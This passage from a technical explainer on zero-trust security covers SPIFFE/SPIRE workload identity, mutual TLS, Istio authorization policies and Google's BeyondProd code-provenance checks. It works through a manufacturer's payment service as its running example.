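Among 92 techniques of medium frequency, those that hardening or isolation can counter appeared less often. Among 200 rarer techniques, neither defense was significantly associated with frequency. Techniques that detection can counter were no less common in either group. Menard and colleagues call the overall result mixed, but the data may not support even that conclusion. They excluded the 62 most common techniques, each linked to at least 7,100 incidents. They also counted an incident toward every technique associated with its type of attack, whether or not the attackers had used it.

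The wider literature has the same gap. *The Erosion of Cybersecurity Zero-Trust Principles Through Generative AI* (Xu, Gondal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 10 surveys and 136 primary studies and found that 98% offered only partial real-world validation or none. In the survey in *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (2025), many managers took no position on whether zero trust was effective, although opinion leaned toward yes.

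Counting breaches may be the wrong way to test zero trust. *Zero Trust Doesn't Mean Zero Breaches*, from Forrester, the firm where Kindervag coined the term, says that zero trust limits the "blast radius" of an attack but does not promise to prevent every attack. A fair study would compare how far intruders got after breaking into similar organizations with and without zero trust, which none of these studies does.

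### Is it mostly marketing?

*Evaluating Zero Trust Network Access* (Carstensen, 2025) tested five leading products against criteria drawn from NIST's guide and a federal maturity model, and concluded that many products sold as zero trust fall short of their advertising. *Beyond the Tunnel* (Cheung, 2026) compared a VPN with a proxy that checks users' identities. The two handled identity similarly because both used the same identity provider to authenticate users, so a company that buys the newer product for stronger logins may already have them.

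In Watts's figures, about 30% of zero trust strategies used only existing technology, and about half combined old and new. Organizations may have just relabeled their existing equipment, but reusing it could also be sound practice, since Rose and colleagues say many organizations already have some of the parts.

The criticism is much weaker against the design itself, whose requirements a company can test. The manufacturer can send a payment request from the wrong program, from a server with a missing patch, or over a session that has been open since morning, and see which get through. The benefits remain poorly measured, but the manufacturer doesn't need survey data to justify blocking the sales laptop's payment.

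## How does software prove its identity without a stored secret?

The manufacturer's payment rule requires proof that the caller is the invoice service, and NIST's guide does not explain how a service should supply it. A password saved in a file can easily leak when a developer uploads the file with the source code or an intruder reads the disk. The manufacturer could move the password into a vault, a program that stores secrets and releases them to approved callers, but the invoice service would then need another secret to open the vault.

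Engineers call this the bootstrapping problem. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that addresses it by defining how to name programs and certify those names. SPIRE is the reference software that implements the standard. The SPIFFE handbook, *Solving the Bottom Turtle*, takes its title from the old joke that the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on down.

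SPIRE identifies a program using information that other trusted components already hold. A cloud provider has a record of the machines it has started for the manufacturer, and each machine's operating system keeps track of the programs it is running. SPIRE collects this evidence and checks it against what an administrator has registered, a process called attestation. If the two match, SPIRE issues the program a credential.

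### Names and credentials

A SPIFFE ID is a name of the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. The manufacturer might call its service `spiffe://factory.example/finance/invoice-service`. Here `factory.example` is the trust domain, which usually stands for an organization or one environment within it, such as testing. The administrator decides what the path means.

No central authority registers trust domains, so two companies could pick the same name. SPIFFE's identity specification allows this because each trust domain signs credentials with its own keys, so a credential from one company fails verification at the other. A domain's public keys make up its trust bundle, which the payments service needs to verify a caller's credential. The SPIRE server keeps the matching private keys and uses them to sign credentials.

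Programs mostly use two forms of credential. The first is an X.509 certificate, the format secure websites use. It contains the invoice service's SPIFFE ID and a public key, and the service holds the matching private key.

The second form is a JSON Web Token (JWT), which, like most tokens, works for anyone who holds it. It is useful when a gateway between two services ends the encrypted connection. The payments service then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the invoice service's, but a token can pass through the gateway with the request. To limit misuse, SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* requires every token to have an expiry time and an audience, which is the service that may accept it, and strongly recommends naming only one audience. If a token named both the payments service and a reporting service, the reporting service could reuse it to order payments in the invoice service's name.

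SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* defines a newer third form, still at the "incubating" stage, that combines features of both. The token can pass through gateways, but it contains a public key, and the caller must prove that it holds the matching private key. SPIFFE recommends tying that proof to one action and its parameters, so that an attacker who intercepts the proof for a $4,200 payment to supplier 118 cannot use it to pay anyone else. The underlying format comes from *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body.

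An administrator can add other facts to some credentials, but SPIFFE advises caution. A credential stays valid until it expires, even if a fact in it has changed, so it is a poor place for roles and access policies. The manufacturer should keep its $10,000 limit in the payment rule, where a change takes effect at once.

SPIFFE also leaves authorization to other systems, as Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, points out, so the manufacturer still needs its payment rule.

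### How the invoice service gets its certificate

A SPIRE installation has a central server and a program called an agent on every machine that runs workloads. (A SPIRE agent is ordinary background software and has nothing to do with AI agents.) An administrator first has to register the invoice service. SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* lists three parts of a registration entry, which the manufacturer might fill in like this:

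| Part | Meaning | Value for the invoice service |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | The name to issue | `spiffe://factory.example/finance/invoice-service` |
| Parent ID | The machines that may host the program | The finance servers |
| Selectors | Attributes the program must have | User ID 1200, service account `invoices`, one particular image digest |

The user ID is the operating system account that the program runs under. The service account here belongs to Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many machines. A container image is the package a program starts from, and its digest is a fingerprint computed from the package's contents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) includes the image digest among the properties that SPIRE can check.

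SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* traces how a certificate reaches a program on Amazon's cloud. For the invoice service, the steps are:

1. The SPIRE agent starts on a finance server and obtains an identity document from Amazon that describes this particular virtual machine.
2. The agent sends the document to the SPIRE server, which checks it with Amazon and can look up further details, such as the machine's labels. If the document is valid, the server issues the agent a certificate of its own. This is node attestation.
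3. The server sends the agent the registration entries for that machine. The agent generates keys for the programs in those entries, has the server sign their certificates, and stores the results in a cache.
4. The invoice service starts and calls the Workload API, a local interface through which programs collect their credentials. It presents no password or token.
5. The agent finds out from the operating system which process is calling, then gathers that process's user ID, service account and image digest. This is workload attestation.
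6. The agent compares these attributes with the registration entries. If all the selectors in the invoice service's entry match, the agent gives the process its certificate, private key and trust bundle.

The invoice service can now present its certificate to the payments service, which verifies it against the bundle. The bank may still require a fixed key, which the payments service has to store somewhere. Otsuka and colleagues report that version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secrets store, accepts SPIFFE credentials directly. The payments service could therefore use its own certificate to fetch the bank's key from Vault, without needing a password.

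Machines outside Amazon's cloud need other evidence for step 2. A physical server can use a key in a built-in security chip, and a machine in a Kubernetes cluster can use a token that Kubernetes issues. If nothing else is available, an administrator can generate a join token, which works once. The token expires after ten minutes by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

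A join token is a secret, so SPIRE does not eliminate secrets in every case, but nobody has to store the token for long. The agent also needs to recognize the real server the first time it connects, so the administrator installs a copy of the trust bundle with the agent. The bundle contains only public keys, so it does not need to be kept secret, but an attacker who replaced it could impersonate the server.

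The manufacturer therefore still has to trust the operating system, Kubernetes, and either Amazon or the maker of the security chip. Segat argues that, in general, such trust can be moved but never removed. But none of these parties has to give the invoice service a password that it could leak.

### What the registration entry leaves open

A certificate proves only as much as the registration entry requires. If the manufacturer registered the invoice service by user ID alone, any program running as user 1200 on a finance server could get the invoice service's certificate. Adding the image digest to the entry prevents that, but then the manufacturer must update the entry for every release, or the new version gets no certificate and payments stop. Even a matching digest does not show that anyone reviewed the code.

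Old entries are also a risk, because if the manufacturer retires a service and forgets to delete its entry, a program with the same attributes could later claim that service's name. An administrator can set a date for SPIRE to delete an entry, but the configuration reference warns that this option is for managing data and is not a security feature.

Identical copies of a program may share a name. If the manufacturer runs five copies of the invoice service under one registration entry, all five have the same SPIFFE ID. Copies on the same machine may also receive the same certificate from the agent's cache. The payments log would then show that the invoice service made a payment but not which copy made it, and the manufacturer could not block one hijacked copy by its name. To tell the copies apart, it would have to register them separately, using an attribute that the agent can observe and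 that differs between them.

### How long a stolen credential works

SPIRE limits the damage from theft mainly by issuing credentials that expire quickly. The configuration reference gives these defaults:

| Item | Default lifetime |
|---|---|
| X.509 certificate | 1 hour |
| JWT | 5 minutes |
| Server's signing key | 24 hours |
| Join token | 10 minutes |

Suppose the invoice service receives a certificate at 9:00 and a thief copies it and its private key at 9:10. The thief can impersonate the service for 50 minutes, until the certificate expires at 10:00. A JWT issued at 9:09 and stolen at 9:10 would work for four minutes, and only at the service it names. A stolen password would work until somebody changed it, which could take years.

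At one $9,500 payment every ten seconds, fifty minutes is still long enough for the $2.85 million fraud described earlier. In four minutes with the token, the thief could make 24 payments, a total of $228,000.

The agent sends the service a new certificate before the old one expires. If it does so halfway through each certificate's one-hour lifetime, the service's current certificate always has between 30 and 60 minutes left. But renewal does not cancel the old certificate, so a copy made at 9:10 works until 10:00 even though the service received a new one at 9:30.

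Revoking a credential before it expires is harder. The Workload API can deliver lists of revoked certificates, but Segat notes that SPIRE relies on letting credentials expire. SPIFFE defines no way to announce that a token of the newer third form has been revoked. If a signing key is compromised, an administrator can publish a trust bundle without it. Services that receive the new bundle then reject every credential the key signed, including those of services that were not attacked.

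Shorter lifetimes would give a thief less time to use a stolen credential, but they would also increase the load on the server and leave less time to repair it if it fails. With one-hour certificates renewed at the halfway point, an outage that begins just before a renewal leaves the invoice service 30 minutes before its certificate expires, compared with five minutes for ten-minute certificates.

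None of these lifetimes helps much against an intruder who stays on the machine. Someone who controls the invoice service's process can keep collecting fresh certificates from the agent. Someone who controls the whole machine can take the keys of every program in the agent's cache, or falsify the attributes the operating system reports. SPIRE limits the damage by sending each agent only the entries for its own machine. An intruder on a finance server could impersonate the invoice service but should not be able to impersonate payroll if payroll runs on a different machine.

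The SPIRE server is a far more valuable target, because whoever obtains its signing key can create a credential for any name in the trust domain. The server can keep the key in memory, in a file on disk, or in a separate key management service.

### SPIRE at Uber

Uber's *Our Journey Adopting SPIFFE/SPIRE* is the most detailed published account of a large deployment. Uber has about 4,500 services across four clouds and runs SPIRE agents on more than 250,000 machines. Its engineers have worked with SPIFFE/SPIRE since mid-2018. They ruled out identity systems tied to one cloud provider because every service has to work with every other, wherever it runs.

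Uber put the code for using SPIFFE in a shared library for its two main programming languages so that thousands of developers would not have to learn the standard. The library collects and renews credentials, attaches them to outgoing requests, and checks incoming ones against each service's access policy. Most of the difficulties Uber describes came from keeping the identity system running.

The agent is part of the standard operating system image on every machine, so upgrading it means coordinating with the other teams that use the image. To find broken agents, a monitor on each machine requests a credential every ten seconds. Engineers first counted failures, but this caused false alarms when a machine was busy or was entering or leaving service. They switched to a score that rises with each failure and falls with each success, and set the alarm threshold about halfway up the scale. This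 was reliable enough for Uber to automatically reboot machines with bad agents, except machines that store a lot of data.

Registration entries also have to be updated as programs and machines constantly move. Uber built "bridge" services that get each program's location from its scheduling systems and update SPIRE to match. Some schedulers notify the bridges of changes, but others have to be polled. The bridges also poll the schedulers that send notifications, but less often, to catch missed or duplicate messages. Uber identifies most programs by labels on their containers, so it trusts the software that launches containers to label them correctly. A mistake in that software, or a break-in, could give a program the wrong identity.

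Memory was another constraint. Uber often registers a program for a whole group of machines, so each agent in the group might have to hold thousands of credentials. Engineers changed the agent to keep only recently used ones. This let them register about 2.5 times as many programs per group and cut processor use by 40%, because there were fewer signing requests. They also spread reads across several copies of the database.

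These groups weaken SPIRE's protection against a captured machine. Uber's engineers reject registering every identity on every machine, because one break-in would then compromise them all. But an attacker who captures a machine entitled to thousands of identities can still request any of them, even if the machine's cache is smaller. The manufacturer could assign each machine only the identities it needs because it has far fewer programs.

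The account shows that SPIRE can operate at this scale, though it comes from Uber's own engineers, one of whom sits on SPIFFE's steering committee. It gives no figures for attacks prevented or staff time spent. Otsuka and colleagues also name the payments company Block as a production user but do not report the size of its deployment.

### Accepting names from another organization

The manufacturer's bank might have its own trust domain, `bank.example`, and a program that calls the payments service when a payment bounces. The payments service needs the bank's trust bundle to verify that program's certificate. Obtaining the bundle and keeping it current is called federation.

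Under SPIFFE's federation standard, the bank publishes its bundle at a fixed address. The manufacturer's SPIRE server downloads the bundle and checks for changes every five minutes, unless the bank suggests another interval. This lets the manufacturer verify the bank's programs, but the bank must download the manufacturer's bundle to verify programs in the other direction. Either company can stop trusting the other by deleting its copy of the other's bundle.

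The manufacturer has to be sure that the bundle really comes from the bank. It can rely on an ordinary website certificate, which is easier, but the issuers of those certificates often verify an applicant by sending a challenge over the network. SPIFFE warns that this may surprise companies that adopted SPIFFE to stop trusting the network. Alternatively, the bank's download server can identify itself with a SPIFFE credential. AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting AI agents, notes that the partners then have to exchange their first bundles by hand. Their gateways also have to pass the traffic through without decrypting it, which many companies restrict or forbid.

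The manufacturer must also keep the bank's keys separate from its own. If it pooled them, the bank could sign a certificate for `spiffe://factory.example/finance/invoice-service` and the payments service would accept it. With separate bundles, the service accepts certificates signed by the bank only for names that begin with `spiffe://bank.example`.

Segat objects that, within that limit, SPIRE federation trusts the whole domain. The payments service can restrict the call to one SPIFFE ID, but it cannot check how carefully the bank matched that name to a program. Criminals who took over the bank's SPIRE server could issue themselves any of the bank's names.

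All of this assumes that the two organizations have agreed to connect. The IETF's *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (2026), an early draft, notes that a service has no interoperable way to find the keys of a trust domain it has never encountered. The draft proposes a method but deliberately does not address whether the domain deserves trust, so a fraudster with a properly run trust domain would pass the check.

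### Identity from the cloud provider

Large cloud providers already give programs an identity without a stored key. For example, a program on one of Google's machines can request a token from a local address that only programs on that machine can reach. For a manufacturer that runs everything in one cloud, this provides much of what SPIRE does, without having to maintain SPIRE's server and agents.

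Programs that run elsewhere can use workload identity federation, which Google Cloud introduced in 2021 and other providers have since adopted. Suppose the invoice service runs on Amazon's cloud and needs to save bills in an archive on Google's:

1. The invoice service sends a credential from its own issuer to Google's token service.
2. The token service checks the signature and the conditions that the manufacturer has set, such as which program the credential must name.
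3. If they are met, it returns a Google token, which the invoice service uses to reach the archive.

SPIRE federation has no such exchange, and a program keeps the same name in every system it calls. Segat finds that the exchange allows finer control, because the administrator can set conditions on each credential and choose which local permissions it grants. But someone must register each outside issuer by hand, and Amazon and Google use different languages for the conditions.

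Segat still prefers SPIRE as a foundation, mainly because its credentials are based on attestation of the particular program, whereas a token service can only verify the statements in a credential. This advantage is clear within one organization but smaller between organizations, because the manufacturer cannot observe the bank's attestation and relies on the bank's signature under either system. To address this, Segat proposes adding token exchange and remote attestation to SPIRE, but so far this is only a design.

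Companies can also combine the two. SPIRE already uses Amazon's identity document to recognize the finance server, and the invoice service could present its SPIFFE token to Google's token service instead of storing a Google key.

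## How do two services check each other on each call?

The invoice service now has a certificate, and the payments service has the keys to verify it. The two services can use these in mutual TLS. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. On the web, usually only the site presents a certificate, and the visitor logs in afterwards with a password. In mutual TLS, both sides present a certificate when they connect.

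### The handshake

Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, makes the client's certificate optional, so the payments service has to ask for it. The full exchange goes like this:

1. The invoice service sends a fresh random number, a list of the TLS versions and ciphers it supports, and a temporary public key.
2. The payments service picks from the list and replies with a random number and a temporary public key of its own. Each side combines its own temporary private key with the other's public key and gets the same secret, which an eavesdropper can't work out. They encrypt everything after this message.
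3. The payments service asks for a client certificate. An ordinary website leaves this message out.
4. The payments service sends its own certificate and signs the whole conversation so far with the matching private key. It also sends a checksum of the conversation, computed with the shared secret.
5. The invoice service verifies all three against its trust bundle and the conversation it has seen, and confirms that the certificate names the payments service.
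6. The invoice service sends its own certificate, signature and checksum, and the payments service verifies them in turn.
7. The invoice service sends its request to pay supplier 118 $4,200.

A thief without the private key fails at step 6. Replaying an old signature doesn't help, because each conversation contains new random numbers.

The handshake establishes who is at each end, but Rescorla leaves the software built on TLS to interpret the certificates. TLS also allows resumption, in which two parties that have completed a handshake reconnect using a key derived from it, without sending their certificates again. A company that regularly closes connections to force a new certificate check must therefore restrict resumption too.

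### Moving the checks into proxies

Uber put its identity code in a shared library. A service mesh puts this work in proxies instead, which are separate programs in the path of the traffic, so developers don't have to change their services. Istio, an open-source mesh first released in 2017, originally gave every running copy of a service its own proxy, called a sidecar. According to Istio's *Security*, a call between two services takes this route:

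1. The invoice service sends its request, and the sidecar beside it intercepts the traffic.
2. That sidecar performs the mutual TLS handshake with the payments service's sidecar.
3. The request travels over the encrypted connection between the two sidecars.
4. The payments sidecar checks the request against the access rules and, if they allow it, passes the request to the payments service.

During step 2, the invoice sidecar also checks a list of which identities may run which services. Suppose an attacker has a valid certificate for a test program and diverts the payments traffic to a fake server. The sidecar ends the handshake because the test program's identity is not on the list for the payments service.

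The mesh's control plane issues certificates and sends the proxies their access rules. Each sidecar has its own authorization engine, so in NIST's terms it is both decision point and enforcement point. A payment doesn't have to wait for a central server to answer. But Istio can't guarantee that a policy change will reach every proxy at the same time. The control plane is also a prime target because, according to Istio's *Security Model*, it can issue arbitrary certificates and program the proxies to do anything.

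*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (SP 800-207A; Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), NIST's companion to its 2020 guide, describes how to arrange these parts across a large organization. It recommends a separate control plane for each cluster, a group of machines managed together, so that one failure does not affect every cluster. A global control plane above them keeps the rules uniform and can shut down a cluster's control plane if attackers have taken over the machines it manages.

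Sidecars handle calls within a cluster. An ingress proxy checks calls that arrive from outside, such as the bank's notice that a payment has bounced. An egress proxy checks calls that leave the cluster. It can also present credentials for a service, so the proxy could hold the certificate the manufacturer uses with the bank, and the payments service would never handle it.

### One access rule in words and in code

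The manufacturer wants a rule that the invoice service may create payments and do nothing else on the payments service. On the web, the POST method submits something new, GET reads and DELETE removes. The rule therefore allows the invoice service to send POST requests to the path `/payments`. In Istio's policy format, it looks like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
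metadata:
  name: invoices-may-create-payments
  namespace: finance
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: payments-service
  action: ALLOW
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["factory.example/ns/finance/sa/invoices"]
    to:
    - operation:
        methods: ["POST"]
        paths: ["/payments"]
```

The `selector` sets where the rule applies, here the payments service. The `principals` line gives the caller's name as it appears in the certificate. Istio builds that name from the Kubernetes service account, so it differs from the path the manufacturer chose in SPIRE.

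The sidecar beside the payments service enforces the rule, because an intruder who controls the invoice service can tamper with that service's own sidecar.

If the invoice service sends a DELETE request, the payments sidecar rejects it with a 403 ("forbidden") error. It also rejects requests from any other caller, because once a service has an ALLOW rule, Istio rejects every request that doesn't match one. But the sidecar allows a payment of $420,000, because the rule covers only the caller, the method and the path.

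### What SP 800-207A requires

Chandramouli and Butcher call a rule like this an identity-tier policy. A network-tier policy uses addresses instead, as in their example "permit calls from 192.168.10.0/24 subnet to 10.0.0.31." Cloud systems often move programs between machines, so someone has to keep updating the addresses. An identity-tier rule stays the same when the program moves, and people can tell what it is for by reading it.

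However, they don't recommend dropping network-tier policies. Some regulations and industry standards still require them, including PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, and a caller's location is still useful evidence of risk. They suggest loosening the network rules so that those rules rarely change, and putting the detail in the identity rules. They argue that this combination is more secure than either tier alone, but provide no measurements. Butcher's employer, Tetrate, sells service mesh software.

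Organizations often do not know which of their services legitimately call each other. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest using the mesh's records to list the calls services make today, then writing rules that allow those calls. This is practical, but if an intruder is already making calls, the new rules could allow the intruder's calls too. Someone who knows the business should review the list before the rules are written.

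The document sets out five checks to make while the software is running:

1. **Encryption.** Services encrypt every connection between them, wherever they run.
2. **Service authentication.** Each service presents a short-lived credential when it connects and authenticates again regularly.
3. **Service authorization.** Detailed rules determine which service may call which, and the proxy can consult an outside system for rules it can't apply itself.
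4. **User authentication.** The person behind a request logs in with a method that resists phishing. A signed token then carries that person's identity, and each service along the way verifies it.
5. **User authorization.** For each request, the system checks that this person may act on this resource.

The mesh can provide the first three for the invoice service. The fourth depends on the document's assumption that "all application requests are triggered by user actions," but the invoice service processes a folder of bills overnight with nobody logged in. Because there is no login to verify, the manufacturer can either leave out the two user checks for that service or assign a responsible employee to it.

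### One authentication for 90,000 calls

Chandramouli and Butcher write that services would ideally authenticate each other on every request, but that this would be "highly disruptive" to response times. Services therefore authenticate once per connection and limit the risk by keeping connections short, usually no longer than the lifetime of the service's certificate and sometimes as short as 15 to 30 minutes.

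That still allows a lot of calls. The manufacturer makes only about 40 payments a day, but a large company's invoice service might make 50 calls a second, most of them to look up the status of a bill. At that rate, a 30-minute connection would carry 90,000 calls on one authentication, and a 15-minute connection 45,000.

The payments sidecar can still authorize each of those calls separately by comparing the call's method and path with the current rules. This matches the most sensible reading of NIST's 2020 guide, which is that a service can reuse proof of identity within a session but must check permission again on each call.

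Authenticating once per connection, rather than on every call, gives up less security than one might expect. Keys from the handshake protect every call, so an outsider can't insert a request into an open connection. An intruder who takes over the invoice service can send requests, but could also use the service's private key to pass a new handshake on every call.

The main drawback is that a stolen credential can work for longer. In the earlier example, a thief copied the invoice service's certificate and key at 9:10 and could use them until 10:00. If connections can last 30 minutes, the thief can open one at 9:59 and use it until 10:29, because the services do not authenticate again while it is open. At one $9,500 payment every ten seconds, the extra 29 minutes are worth about $1.7 million.

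In an emergency, the manufacturer should therefore change the access rule instead of waiting for the certificate to expire. Once the payments sidecar receives the change, it rejects the thief's next call, even on an open connection.

### Rules that the proxy can't express

The manufacturer's limits on suppliers and amounts depend on the body of the request, which the Istio rule doesn't examine. Envoy, the proxy software that Istio uses, can hand such decisions to a separate authorization service, as its *External Authorization* documentation describes. Envoy holds the request and sends its details to that service. If the service refuses, Envoy returns a 403 error to the caller.

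One such service is Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. The manufacturer could write its supplier list and payment limit as a policy for the engine, without changing the payments service. Open Policy Agent's *Overview & Architecture* recommends running the engine next to the proxy, because a call over the network would be slower and could fail. The engine also has a dry-run mode, which lets every request through and logs what the policy would have decided. This is useful for testing a new rule, but the payment limit won't be enforced if someone forgets to turn the mode off.

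One Envoy setting that matters a great deal for payments is how much of each request it sends to the policy engine. A sample configuration in Envoy's documentation sends at most 1,024 bytes of the body and accepts a partial message, so the engine might never receive a payment amount that appears later in the body. The manufacturer should reject requests that are too long to check in full.

The second setting, `failure_mode_allow`, lets requests through if the engine returns an error or can't be reached. By default, Envoy waits 200 milliseconds for an answer. With this setting on, an attacker could remove the payment limit by overloading the engine. With it off, the same attack would stop all payments, which is inconvenient but much safer for a service that moves money.

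### Meshes without sidecars

Each copy of a service needs its own sidecar, which uses computing resources, and adding sidecars to existing services means restarting those services. These drawbacks led to designs that share proxies among services. Chandramouli, Butcher and Callaghan (2024) reported in a NIST draft, *Service Mesh Proxy Models for Cloud-Native Applications*, that most meshes in production still used sidecars. Istio's *Quickstart* now describes its sidecar-free design, ambient mode, as the "new and improved model", though Istio still fully supports sidecars.

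Ambient mode divides the sidecar's work between two kinds of proxy. A node proxy on each machine handles mutual TLS for all the meshed services there. It can enforce rules about connections (Layer 4), such as one allowing the invoice service to connect to the payments service, but it doesn't read requests. Rules about request methods and paths (Layer 7) need a second proxy, called a waypoint, which several services can share. The manufacturer's POST rule would therefore need a waypoint in front of the payments service.

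The designs expose keys to different attacks. An intruder who takes over a service with a sidecar can also steal the sidecar's key. In ambient mode the service can't access its key, but an intruder who takes over the node proxy gets the keys of every meshed service on the machine. Istio's *Sidecar or ambient?* rates the sidecar's security model "strongest" and ambient mode's "strong."

Chandramouli and colleagues say the node proxy may be harder to break into because it leaves reading web requests to the waypoint. Reading them takes complex code that processes text an attacker can control, and most of Envoy's past vulnerabilities were in that kind of code. But a compromised waypoint can read, change or drop traffic for every service behind it, so the payments service should probably have its own waypoint.

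Ambient mode also lets a caller outside the mesh bypass the POST rule. Istio's *Ambient data plane* explains that the caller's node proxy sends a request through the waypoint. A caller outside the mesh has no such proxy, so its request goes directly to the payments service's machine. The node proxy there can still enforce connection rules, so the manufacturer should have it accept connections to the payments service only from the waypoint's identity.

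### How the wrong call gets through

Istio's proxies start in permissive mode, in which they accept both unencrypted traffic and mutual TLS. Training material for Big Bang, a US Defense Department software platform, explains that a connection fails if only one side requires mutual TLS, so without permissive mode a company would have to switch both services at the same moment. The danger is that the company leaves permissive mode on after the switch.

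An unencrypted caller has no verified name, so it would fail the manufacturer's ALLOW rule, which requires a particular name. But if the manufacturer had written only a DENY rule that blocks the marketing service by name, the marketing service could connect without encryption and the rule would not match. Istio strongly recommends strict mode, which accepts only mutual TLS, for any rule that depends on the caller's identity.

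Strict mode is not enough without access rules. Istio's *Security Best Practices* warns that mutual TLS by itself lets anyone with a valid certificate reach a service, and Istio allows every request to a service that has no authorization policy. A company that installs the mesh without adding policies still relies on a perimeter, now defined by certificates instead of network addresses. Istio recommends first adding a policy that refuses everything, then allowing particular calls. A forgotten rule then causes an outage that somebody will notice, rather than leaving a service open without anyone knowing.

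The proxy and the service may also interpret the same request differently. Suppose the manufacturer blocks the path `/payments/export`, and an attacker requests `/payments//export`. Under Istio's default settings, the proxy lets the request through because the path doesn't match the rule, but the payments service may ignore the extra slash and return the export. Istio can merge the slashes before it checks the rule. An ALLOW rule that lists exact paths is safer, because the proxy rejects any spelling that isn't listed.

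Some traffic never reaches the proxy. Sidecars capture only TCP, the protocol that carries web requests, and by default they skip incoming traffic on some ports, including the one for remote logins. A hijacked invoice service could also remove the redirection on its own side and send suppliers' bank details directly to an attacker's server. Istio guarantees only that a caller can't bypass another service's sidecar, so the payment rule still holds, but the manufacturer can't rely on the invoice service's sidecar to stop data from leaving. For that, the manufacturer needs an egress proxy and a network rule that blocks every other way out, which is a good reason to keep some network-tier policies.

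A rule can also work as written without taking into account who made the request. Suppose the manufacturer adds a web page where staff can ask the invoice service to release a payment early. The payments sidecar receives the same certificate from the invoice service whether the request came from the finance director or an intern. The sidecar can tell them apart only if the invoice service passes along a token that identifies the employee and the sidecar checks it.

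Istio can verify such tokens, but by default it rejects only invalid ones and accepts requests that have no token. Unless the manufacturer adds a rule requiring a token, the intern's request could get through without one. In ambient mode, this check needs a waypoint because the node proxy can't apply rules about individual users. A rule about which employee may release which payment would probably also need an external policy engine. The manufacturer could manage without these checks while the invoice service worked alone, but an AI agent that pays bills for an employee will need them on every payment.

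## How can access depend on which code is running?

SPIRE's check of a program's image digest does not protect against someone who can register new digests. Suppose an employee of the manufacturer has permission to edit SPIRE's registration entries. He changes the invoice service on his laptop so that it pays a company he owns, registers the new digest and starts the altered version. SPIRE gives it a genuine certificate, and the payments service accepts its requests.

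In December 2019, Google published BeyondProd, the security model for its production services. The model is partly meant to reduce insider risk, a term Google also applies to outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. Like BeyondCorp, BeyondProd does not base trust on network location. In *BeyondProd*, Baker (2020) explains that trust in a service depends instead on its identity and code provenance. Code provenance is verifiable evidence of which source code a program was built from, who built it and how. Google lists trusted hardware as a third basis for trust.

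Google describes the change as a move from "job identity" to "code identity". Under code identity, trusting the invoice service means trusting one piece of reviewed code, rather than everyone who can run a program in the service's name, as under job identity.

### From the chip to the certificate

Google's production programs run on Borg, the internal system that inspired Kubernetes. A program on Borg gets its certificate only if both the machine and the code pass a series of checks.

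The first check happens when a server starts up. Every server has a key and certificate, called its machine credential, that it uses to authenticate itself to other servers. Google keeps this credential encrypted on disk. On servers with Titan, a security chip that Google designed, each layer of startup software measures the next before handing over control, often by computing a hash. Titan releases the credential only if the measurements match a list of approved versions. A server that starts with an altered operating system can't decrypt its credential, so it can't join the cluster.

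Google also uses this mechanism to enforce patches. If researchers find a flaw in version A of the operating system's kernel, Google rolls out version B, issues new machine credentials that only servers running B can decrypt, and revokes the old ones. Servers still running A receive no programs or user data until they are updated. An attacker with physical access could still get the decrypted credential by tapping the connection between the processor and the chip.

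The second part of the chain is Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS), Google's counterpart to mutual TLS. Google began developing it in 2007, when TLS still came bundled with old protocols that didn't meet Google's standards. Borg's central controller sends each program its certificate and private key over an ALTS connection secured by the server's machine credential, so only a server that started with approved software can receive them.

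Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) reports that the controller reissued these certificates about every two days, compared with SPIRE's default lifetime of one hour. Many machine certificates had no expiry date, because a server with a wrong clock might reject valid ones and cause an outage. Google relied instead on a list of revoked certificates, and each side of a connection checked its own copy during the handshake. Revocation can stop the use of a stolen certificate sooner than a one-hour expiry would, but only if somebody notices the theft.

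The last check is on the code. Before the controller issues a certificate, it consults Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which compares the program with a policy that the service's owners have written. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, the policy has three default requirements:

1. Google can trace the program to its source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
2. The code comes from the official repository, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed it.
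3. The settings for the deployment have been through the same review.

If the program fails the policy check, Borg does not start it, even if the person deploying it is otherwise authorized. The dishonest employee's version would fail because it came from a laptop. He couldn't quietly relax the policy either, because policy changes also need review.

### One code change

If the invoice service ran on Borg, a change to the way it matches bills to purchase orders would go like this:

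1. A developer writes the change. At least one other engineer has to approve it, and so do the owners of the system.
2. The central build system turns the code into a program, in an isolated environment that employees can't tamper with. It signs a provenance record listing the source code, the dependencies, the build settings and a hash of the finished program.
3. An engineer responsible for the service asks Borg to deploy the program, and BAB checks the record against the policy.
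4. Borg starts the program and gives it an ALTS certificate.
5. A load balancer gradually moves traffic from the old version to the new one.
6. At least once a day, BAB checks running programs against the latest policies and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply.

*Deploying Code*, a book chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues at Google, divides the check in step 3 into three questions: whether the record's signature is genuine, whether the hash matches this particular program, and whether the record satisfies every rule in the policy.

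The rules have to cover build options as well as source code. Some compilers accept an option that redefines names in the code, so whoever starts the build could use it to raise a $10,000 limit to $10 million without changing the reviewed code. The rules must either check such options or prevent people from choosing them.

Google also had trouble finding the right provenance record. It first kept the records in a database and looked them up by hash. Many different builds produce an empty file, and all empty files have the same hash, so millions of records accumulated under that hash. Lookups overran their 100-millisecond target by several orders of magnitude, and an engineer might learn only that none of 497,129 records met the policy. Spradlin and colleagues recommend sending the record with the program instead.

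### One request for user data

Even a service running reviewed code can have far more access than it needs for any one request. Gmail uses people's address books, which Google Contacts stores. If Contacts checked only that the caller was Gmail, Gmail could request anybody's contacts at any time. Google narrows this access with an end-user context ticket, a short-lived credential that proves which person a request serves.

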